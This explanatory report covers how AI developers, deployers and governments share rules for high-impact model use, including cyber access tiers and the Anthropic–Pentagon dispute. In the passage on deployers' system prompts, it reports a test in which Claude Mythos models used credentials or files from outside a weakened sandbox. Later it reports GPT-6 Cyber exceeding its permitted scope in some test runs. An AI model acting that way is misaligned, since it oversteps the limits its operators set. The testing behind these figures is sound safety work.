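# How AI developers, deployers and governments can share operating rules for high-impact model use

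## What are shared operating rules, and why do one company's rules fall short?

Shared operating rules for artificial intelligence are rules that AI companies, their business customers and governments agree on. They cover who may use a powerful model, for what, with which safeguards, and what must happen when something goes wrong. They mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies train these models, and many other organisations, including government agencies, use them. The companies have their own rules, but it is unclear how far those rules hold when a rival, a customer or an agency follows different ones.

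### The three parties

A developer trains a model and controls its release. Its staff know as much as anyone about what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit what a model does for a user, such as trained refusals, filters, identity checks and monitoring. The developer can also retrain the model, withdraw it or close an account. But it mostly lacks information about the setting in which the model is used. If a hospital's software sends a question about lethal drug doses, the developer receives the text but doesn't know that a pharmacist typed it or that a colleague will check the answer.

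A deployer uses someone else's model in its own product or work. It knows its users and its purpose, and it decides which data and tools the model gets and whether a person reviews the output. It knows much less about the model itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an early analysis by three OpenAI researchers of why AI companies might underinvest in safety, points out that customers cannot judge a complex model's safety directly, just as they cannot judge the safety of aviation software. Waiting to see how often the model fails is a bad plan if one failure could be catastrophic.

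Governments hold classified intelligence on hostile states and criminals, and only they can make a rule compulsory, but their knowledge of the models is largely second-hand. For the riskier uses, US federal guidance directs an agency that cannot access a vendor's code or data to query the model and study its answers, or to give the vendor test data and get back the results. Askell and colleagues note that a regulator who cannot assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lax, and that measuring the risk is hard even for people who understand the technical details.

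A government can also be tester, customer and regulator at once. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test frontier models. Other agencies buy them and depend on what the sellers tell them. According to *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has agencies collect acceptable use policies and system and data cards from vendors of language models, but has cautioned them against demanding sensitive technical information. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential directive of June 2026 calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and gives agencies the added job of protecting frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

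These roles can conflict. A company with an awkward finding about its own model may be willing to tell a tester but much less willing to tell a regulator or a large customer, and all three may work for the same government. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which large developers share safety and security information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

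### Five kinds of rule

Operating rules sort fairly naturally by the moment at which they apply.

- Release rules govern when a model may go out and what must happen first. A developer might hold a model back until outside testers have examined it. The American example is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (the June order), which called for a voluntary process of government access to advanced models before release.
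- Access rules govern who gets which version. A developer might open a model's full cyber capability only to security teams whose identity it has checked, and give everyone else a more restricted version.
- Rules on permitted use govern what a customer may do once inside. The usual form is a usage policy, the developer's published or contractual list of permitted and forbidden uses, with an entry such as "no writing of malware".
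- Monitoring rules govern who watches, and for what. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits, on 29 September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they later agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December.
- Response rules govern what happens after an incident: whom the developer must tell and how soon, and who may suspend the service. The Frontier Model Forum separates reporting, a formal notice to an authority, from response, the work of containing and repairing the damage. A duty to report does not by itself give anybody the capacity to respond.

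Safety training and capability tests are closely related to these rules but distinct from them. Training changes how a model behaves. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for malware still has to decide whether a vetted security firm should get a version without that refusal, and that decision is an access rule. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated network. Someone must still decide what follows from the result, such as limiting models above a certain score to vetted customers, and people who agree on the score can disagree about that decision.

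### High-impact use and "high-impact AI"

Rules this elaborate make sense mainly for high-impact uses, where failure or abuse could seriously harm many people or essential services. Cyber operations, weapons and critical infrastructure are the standard examples.

The US Office of Management and Budget uses a similar phrase more narrowly. Its guidance to federal agencies defines "high-impact AI" as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six areas, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*: civil rights and privacy; access to programmes such as housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets. Agencies must test such systems before deployment,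 assess their impact and monitor them.

The official term covers some small-scale decisions, such as one applicant's job, that are not high-impact in the broader sense. But it applies only when an agency makes a decision, so it excludes a criminal who uses a model to break into a water company. OMB also exempts the intelligence agencies from the required practices. Human review can take a use out of the category too. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), an output generally stops being a "principal basis" when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected, in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, that a tool can heavily influence an outcome and still avoid the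 label. The objection seems right, because when a reviewer sees only the applicants a model ranked highly, the model has still done much of the choosing.

### Why one company's rules leak

If a developer refuses to help a user probe a company's network for weaknesses, the user can switch to a rival with a looser rule or download an open-weight model. Anyone can copy an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer can't control how it is used afterward. The developer that refused loses a customer, and the refusal protects the network only to the extent that its model is better than the alternatives, and only until they catch up.

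A developer's rules can also fail when a deployer changes who can use the model. A developer may allow detailed answers about network attacks because a security firm has promised that only its own analysts will ask, and only about systems they have permission to test. If the firm later puts the same model behind a public website, the questions reaching the developer look the same as before, but the identity checks and permission that justified the answers are gone. This can happen without anyone at the firm acting in bad faith. The product team may never have read the contract, or may have assumed that the model's own refusals would be enough to prevent misuse.

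The agency may first hear of a danger in an incident report, after the event, unless a developer voluntarily briefs it sooner. In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information with each other on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. As of May 2026 they had piloted the sharing among six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum was still exploring what to share with governments. The incidents of 2026 raised questions about who heard what, and when.

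Commercial pressure underlies these problems. A developer does not bear all the harm its loose rules allow, because much of it falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Askell and colleagues describe a possible race to the bottom, in which one company spends less on safety to move faster and its rivals, expecting to fall behind, do the same. They argue that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race in this way because regulation, liability and customers have together raised the industry's minimum safety standard to a level most people accept.

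### A game with two developers

Whether a developer keeps a costly rule under this pressure depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a rule that only vetted customers get their model's full cyber capability, and each can keep the rule or loosen it. The payoffs below are invented units of long-run profit, with A's first.

| | B keeps the rule | B loosens it |
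|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A loosens it | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps its rule, A gets 6 by keeping its own and 8 by loosening it. If B loosens, A gets 0 by keeping and 3 by loosening. A therefore does better by loosening, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both loosen and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both kept their rules.

Now suppose that, with everything else unchanged, loosening alone brings 5 instead of 8 because cautious customers leave or lawsuits follow.

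| | B keeps the rule | B loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| A loosens it | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps its rule, A now prefers to keep its own, 6 against 5. If B loosens, A still prefers to loosen, 3 against 0. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if none of them wanders off after a hare. Trust settles it. Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B keeps its rule, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be A's payoffs when both keep, when A alone keeps, when A alone loosens and when both loosen. A should keep the rule if

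*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the second table's numbers, this is 6*p* > 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so A keeps the rule only if *p* is above three quarters. With the first table's numbers, no value of *p* is high enough for A to keep it.

Whether the real market is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt depends mainly on how much a company gains by loosening its rules alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI safety risks into game-theoretic form, matches capability races to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the Stag Hunt, but these matches are modelling choices rather than measurements. Askell and colleagues expect the gain to be higher when the front-runners are close together, but concede that being first may be worth little, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Short-term sales figures would not settle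 the question either, because the damage from a loose rule may appear years later. The answer probably differs from rule to rule, since refusing to help with a nerve agent loses few paying customers, while restricting cyber work may lose many.

### What a contract, a briefing and a penalty change

A briefing changes what a developer believes. In the second table, suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will keep its rule. Keeping its own rule is then worth 3.6 to A and loosening it is worth 4.2, so A loosens. If a credible briefing on B's practices raises that estimate to 80 per cent, keeping is worth 4.8 and loosening 4.6, so A keeps its rule. The same briefing would not change A's choice in the first table.

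A briefing about the danger itself changes a different payoff, the one each company gets when both loosen their rules. If officials persuade both companies that this would end in a disaster worth −1 to each, then in the first table A would rather keep its rule if B loosens. A's favorite outcome would still be to loosen while B keeps its rule. This makes the game Chicken, in which each side hopes the other will be the careful one.

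Suppose a government customer rewards restraint by offering a purchase contract worth 1 to any developer that keeps the rule. In the second table, this lowers the trust A needs from three quarters to one half. In the first table, the contract is too small to change A's choice. If B keeps the rule, A gets 7 for keeping it and 8 for breaking it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 1 for keeping it and 3 for breaking it. The contract would have to be worth more than 3 for A to keep the rule whatever B does. A contract between A and B would be more direct, but competition law may not allow it. Askell and colleagues stress that developers can agree on a level of safety and still compete on research.

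A penalty makes loosening worse, and its size matters in steps. Take the first table again:

- At an expected cost of 1, both developers still loosen.
- At 2.5, loosening alone brings 5.5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so the game turns into a Stag Hunt and A keeps the rule if *p* is above one half.
- At 4, A keeps the rule whatever B does.

These are expected costs. If an inspector catches one breach in four, the fine must be 16 to produce an expected cost of 4, and any part of a fine that a company can't pay adds no deterrence. The White House Accord is voluntary and relies on something softer than fines. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying of the signatories, "They're going to be policing each other."

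Companies can still sustain restraint, because they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B face the choices in the first table every quarter, and each keeps its rule until it sees the other loosen, then loosens its own for good. Loosening gives A 8 once and 3 every quarter after that, while mutual restraint gives it 6 every quarter. If A values each quarter at a fraction *δ* of the one before, it does at least as well by keeping its rule when *δ* is at least 0.4. If A can hide its loosening for two quarters instead of one, *δ* must be at least about 0.63. Secrecy therefore makes the rule harder to sustain, even though the payoffs in the table are the same.

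Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a much richer model. It concerns the speed of development, so it bears on release rules more than on usage policies. Two profit-seeking firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 while safety work advances at a fixed speed *g*. Once the leading firm's capability passes the safety level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the average danger of racing from the safety line:

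- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, where both advance only as fast as safety does.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The middle range resembles the Stag Hunt, and one example shows why good intentions on one side fail there. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the example's hazard of 0.9 falls in the middle range. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make a profit-maximising leader race.

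Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress until they deploy it, which delays a rival's reaction. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is high enough, but fails at low hazard however short the delay. At intermediate levels of hazard, it survives only if the delay is below a cutoff, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead. An outside evaluator working inside the company shortens the delay. By this account, a developer can gain from opening its laboratory to inspection, since a rival is easier to persuade to hold back if it can check what the developer is doing.

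## How do a developer's rules reach the companies that deploy its models?

A developer's rule passes through several parties before it affects the user. Suppose a bank's security team wants a model that can find flaws in the bank's payment software before criminals do. Criminals would send the model much the same requests, so the developer has to decide how much to check about the bank and how much to rely on the bank to supervise its staff.

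### From usage policy to monitoring

A developer's rules first reach its customers through the usage policy, which applies to all of them. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security teams that want fewer restrictions on Claude models, some uses stay forbidden however much Anthropic trusts the customer. These include denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic can enforce these bans itself, with classifiers that screen requests and block risky ones. But classifiers work on text, so an extortionist who keeps his plans out of the prompt looks much like a penetration tester, someone a company pays to break into its own systems.

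The commercial contract makes the policy binding on the bank and adds terms for the bank's use. By default, Anthropic allows advanced cyber work only for internal use, meaning work on the bank's own code, products and infrastructure. The bank needs separate approval if it also wants to scan software for smaller banks. Anthropic can cut off a customer that does this without approval, but only if it detects the breach.

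The bank then writes its own instructions to the model, usually in a system prompt, a text the model receives before each user's request. The prompt might name the servers open for testing and forbid access to all others. The developer may be able to read this text but can't tell from it whether the bank owns the servers. The model may also go beyond the limits set in the prompt. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). Most of the tasks could not be solved inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's model for vetted customers, used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic designed the test to provoke this behaviour,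 so these are not rates for ordinary work, but the bank would be wise to block the forbidden servers on its network as well as in the prompt.

The next set of rules is the bank's terms for end users, who in this case are its own testers. Anthropic asks a company's in-house red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it doesn't ask to see the approvals. If a tester accesses a supplier's server without permission, the bank can discipline him, but Anthropic will probably never know that he lacked permission.

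Monitoring also sends information from deployers back to the developer. The bank knows who was on shift and what they had permission to test, while the developer can compare accounts across many customers and spot patterns that no single customer would see. The developer can also respond without the bank's help. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

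### One model under two names

Anthropic applies part of its access policy by offering separate products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, launched in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable is on general sale. Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and is available only to vetted customers, all of which were US organisations at launch. Their successors, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), follow the same scheme.

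The bank can do a good deal with the public version of Fable 5.1, including looking for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic does not let the model write exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic also redirects requests for penetration testing and for scanning compiled programs to its less capable Opus models. The limit on scanning could matter to a bank, because banks run a lot of software from vendors who don't share their source code.

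Companies can also use Mythos without joining the vetting programme. Help Net Security reports that business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer fixes them. A bank, for example, gets the strong model's findings, but there is less need to vet the bank because the product is built for one defensive task.

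Fable's safeguards now block fewer cyber requests, but customers can't tell from the number of blocks alone whether the filter is better or just looser. Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect around 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, and in early testing it recorded a further drop of about 60 per cent in cyber blocks with Fable 5.2. The company says the latest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, but part of the September fall came from a rule change that allowed searches for vulnerabilities.

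### Who gets in, and on what terms

Banks are interested in such models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists financial firms among the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier access programme for cyber defenders, when it began in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the separate Cyber Verification Program still covered only Opus and Sonnet models in August. Since October it has had three tiers and has also covered Mythos.

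| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or interbank transfer infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

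Most of the bank's security team would need only Defense Access. To get it, the bank verifies its identity as a business, describes its work and accepts the terms. It also attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic also requires phishing-resistant login and no longer accepts long-lived keys.

Red Team Access requires more proof. The bank has to show that it runs a serious security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme at least a year old. It also has to name the testing team and its leader, provide evidence of skill such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Specialized Access would let the bank's testers attack interbank transfer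 systems. Operating critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, so the bank would have to show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it can't do at the lower tier. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government.

Anthropic can enforce some of these conditions in software. If an organisation on its developer platform exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses the special access until the organisation is back within the limit. But for background checks and test approvals, Anthropic relies mostly on what the customer tells it. Approval is also narrow. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) told a newly approved customer to check that it was using the right organisation ID, and warned that ransomware development would stay blocked regardless of its approval status.

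OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. On 21 November 2026, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Red customers only, and everyone else got the model with standard safeguards. By 30 November, it had extended the reduced refusals to Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still required Red approval. A bank that copied the earlier terms into its staff rules would have had to correct those rules within ten days.

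OpenAI may ask an applicant about its cyber capabilities, its planned work, the workspace it will use and anything else needed to verify the organisation. An individual can apply only for Blue, and must be at least 18, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Everyone must accept a Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids compromising a system without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. A contract does not guarantee approval, and after approval an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects. Developers who connect to OpenAI's models through its programming interface used to get their highest approved tier if they left out the tier setting. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, they get standard safeguards, under which the model refuses requests for exploits.

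OpenAI offers a separate model for the hardest work. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, its launch announcement of 5 November, describes the model as finding and validating exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Red customers need further approval to use it. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, API requests must come from approved networks by default, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. Without safety instructions, the model exceeded its permitted scope in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor, but outsiders have verified little about the model so far.

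### What the bank and the developer owe each other

If the bank applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access, the obligations look roughly like this.

| | Anthropic | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | What each tier allows, what stays forbidden, and its decision on the application | Its legal name, address and registration number; the applicant's identity; the testing team's name, leader and size; the planned work; proof of its security programme |
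| Log | Prompts and answers, for 30 days by default with Mythos models | Who has access; the approval for each test; which systems the team tested; which flaws it found and whom it told |
| Promise | To review blocks that the bank reports as mistaken; to grant a lower tier, if the bank qualifies, during a long review | Internal use only; access only for the named team; the required security controls; prior approval of every test |

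The bank's log goes beyond what Anthropic asks for in an application. But without those records, the bank couldn't show that it had kept its promises.

### What European law adds

Private customers mostly get the terms that a developer chooses to offer, but the EU AI Act sets a minimum for the information they receive. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are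 exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, adds a standard form. Signatories also commit to answering a downstream company's request for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Because of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, text from newer Claude models carries a watermark, and Anthropic offers a detection tool to companies that must check for it.

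The bank is entitled to the documentation if it builds its own flaw-finding tool on the model, but not if its staff simply log in to a finished product. Annex XII also leaves out the results of adversarial tests. Under the Act, those results go to the EU's AI Office for the most capable models, so the bank cannot count on learning how often testers got past the safeguards.

The Act also puts duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, a deployer must follow the supplier's instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, report serious risks and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A bank that scores credit must also assess the system's effect on fundamental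 rights. A tool that only looks for software flaws would normally fall outside the high-risk list, so these duties will apply to the bank's lending model but probably not to the model its security team uses.

### Where the chain weakens

Developers need data to monitor use, but many customers don't want a supplier to keep any. For example, a thief could use a record of unpatched flaws in payment software. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their prompts and answers. In April 2026, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded these customers from the verification programme. In June, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* by the analyst firm Forrester, Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for all traffic to its new models. Forrester warned that governments might now be able to see what is collected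 for safety monitoring.

Anthropic has since made concessions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* allows eligible customers of the verification programme to keep zero data retention for now. A new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will run automated checks on data that stays in the customer's own cloud storage, and by default the customer will do any human review. This suits a bank that worries about a rogue employee. It is much weaker when the customer itself is the wrongdoer, because the customer would be reviewing alerts about its own misuse. The developer would then have to rely on the automated checks and on having vetted the customer well.

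Resellers make it harder to see who is asking. The bank might reach Claude through a cloud company, and these companies handle monitoring differently. On Google's platform, the customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of safety flags, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption from data retention.

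The bank might also hire a security firm that uses the model. Anthropic allows this if the firm is approved, its own staff run the model, and the client receives only finished, reviewed work. The client needs no vetting because it never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell or embed their access, but through a separate programme it lets approved partners put its cyber models into security products and managed services. Partners build and validate the product, including its safeguards, with support from OpenAI engineers. This gives OpenAI a say in the design, though it will still know less about the partner's customers than the partner does.

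The chain of rules from developer to deployer doesn't cover open-weight models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is strongest for independent researchers, who, unlike banks, can't apply for Red. Vetting may also drive away some legitimate users, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* raises the possibility that people will respond to identity checks by moving elsewhere.

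### Should the deployer have the last word?

There is a good case for letting the bank decide, because its managers know the setting, and a developer that overrules them based on a prompt will often be wrong. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. A developer that drives careful customers to a rival also can no longer see what they do.

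But the bank can give permission only for its own systems. Suppose its team writes a working exploit for a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. The same exploit may work against a hospital until someone patches the flaw. This scenario is realistic, since OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to help develop exploits for 948 kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. The bank's managers can accept the risk of an attack on their own servers, but the hospital never agreed to the risk of a leak. An intruder who takes over a tester's account also gets all the discretion that the developer gave the bank.

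It seems best to let the deployer decide questions that only it has the knowledge to answer, such as who may test which system and when, and to let the developer keep the final say over uses that endanger outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI both do something close to this. This division works badly for exploits of shared software, because a deployer such as a bank knows the context but outsiders bear much of the harm. For these exploits, a developer could reasonably also ask the bank to promise to report the flaw quickly to whoever maintains the software. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists that promise in its published application requirements.

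## Who decides when a government customer wants uses the developer forbids?

A government agency, like any other deployer, can reject a developer's terms and buy elsewhere. But its government can also change the law and punish the developer, and it claims to speak for the third parties whom the developer's limits protect. This became a practical problem in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tried to exclude the company from all defence work.

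### From a contract clause to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), whose account of these facts is largely undisputed. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these bans or see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon raised no security concern about the terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a two-year agreement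 worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, while they were still negotiating, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

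Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

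Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March he formalized the designation under two statutes. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the order that followed gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The military kept using Claude in the meantime, and the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports that the military relied heavily on the model to choose targets in Iran.

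### Two statutes, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each statute. Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. At a hearing on 24 March, S&P Global reported, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's announcement about contractors had no legal effect. The lawyer also conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without the department's consent. Two days later Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures while the case continued, and the government appealed.

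In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a hearing. She also found the designation arbitrary and contrary to § 3252, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". By then the government had backed away from its main security argument, that Anthropic kept a back door into models it had already delivered. According to MeriTalk, Lin also ruled against orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products. The government won on the claims against agencies such as NASA and the Commerce Department, where the record showed no final decision.

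Neither side disputed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and Lin did not order it to keep Claude or accept the two bans. She did not have to decide whether the bans were wise, because the case was about how the government had punished Anthropic for defending them.

The case under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, had the opposite result. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain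 tasks, and that its motive doesn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority's reading of the statute is very broad, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now presumptively reaches every government contractor. Anthropic seems right about the definition, though Hegseth also had to find that the exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

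| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Practical effect | The Pentagon cannot rely on this designation | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the rest of the federal government may still buy it |
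| Position in late November | Judgment in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled; government expected to appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided |

In early September, a week after Lin's judgment, Michael wrote that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. He was right about the designation under § 4713, though his statement looked at first like defiance of Lin. She had ruled only on the separate designation under § 3252, and the D.C. Circuit had not yet decided its case.

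The status of the appeals in California is less clear. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against the August judgment, but it is unclear whether it did. In Washington, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the panel's decision. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

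Anthropic might not get the work back even if it wins in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is close to finishing its move to other suppliers, which no court has forbidden.

### The case for the Pentagon

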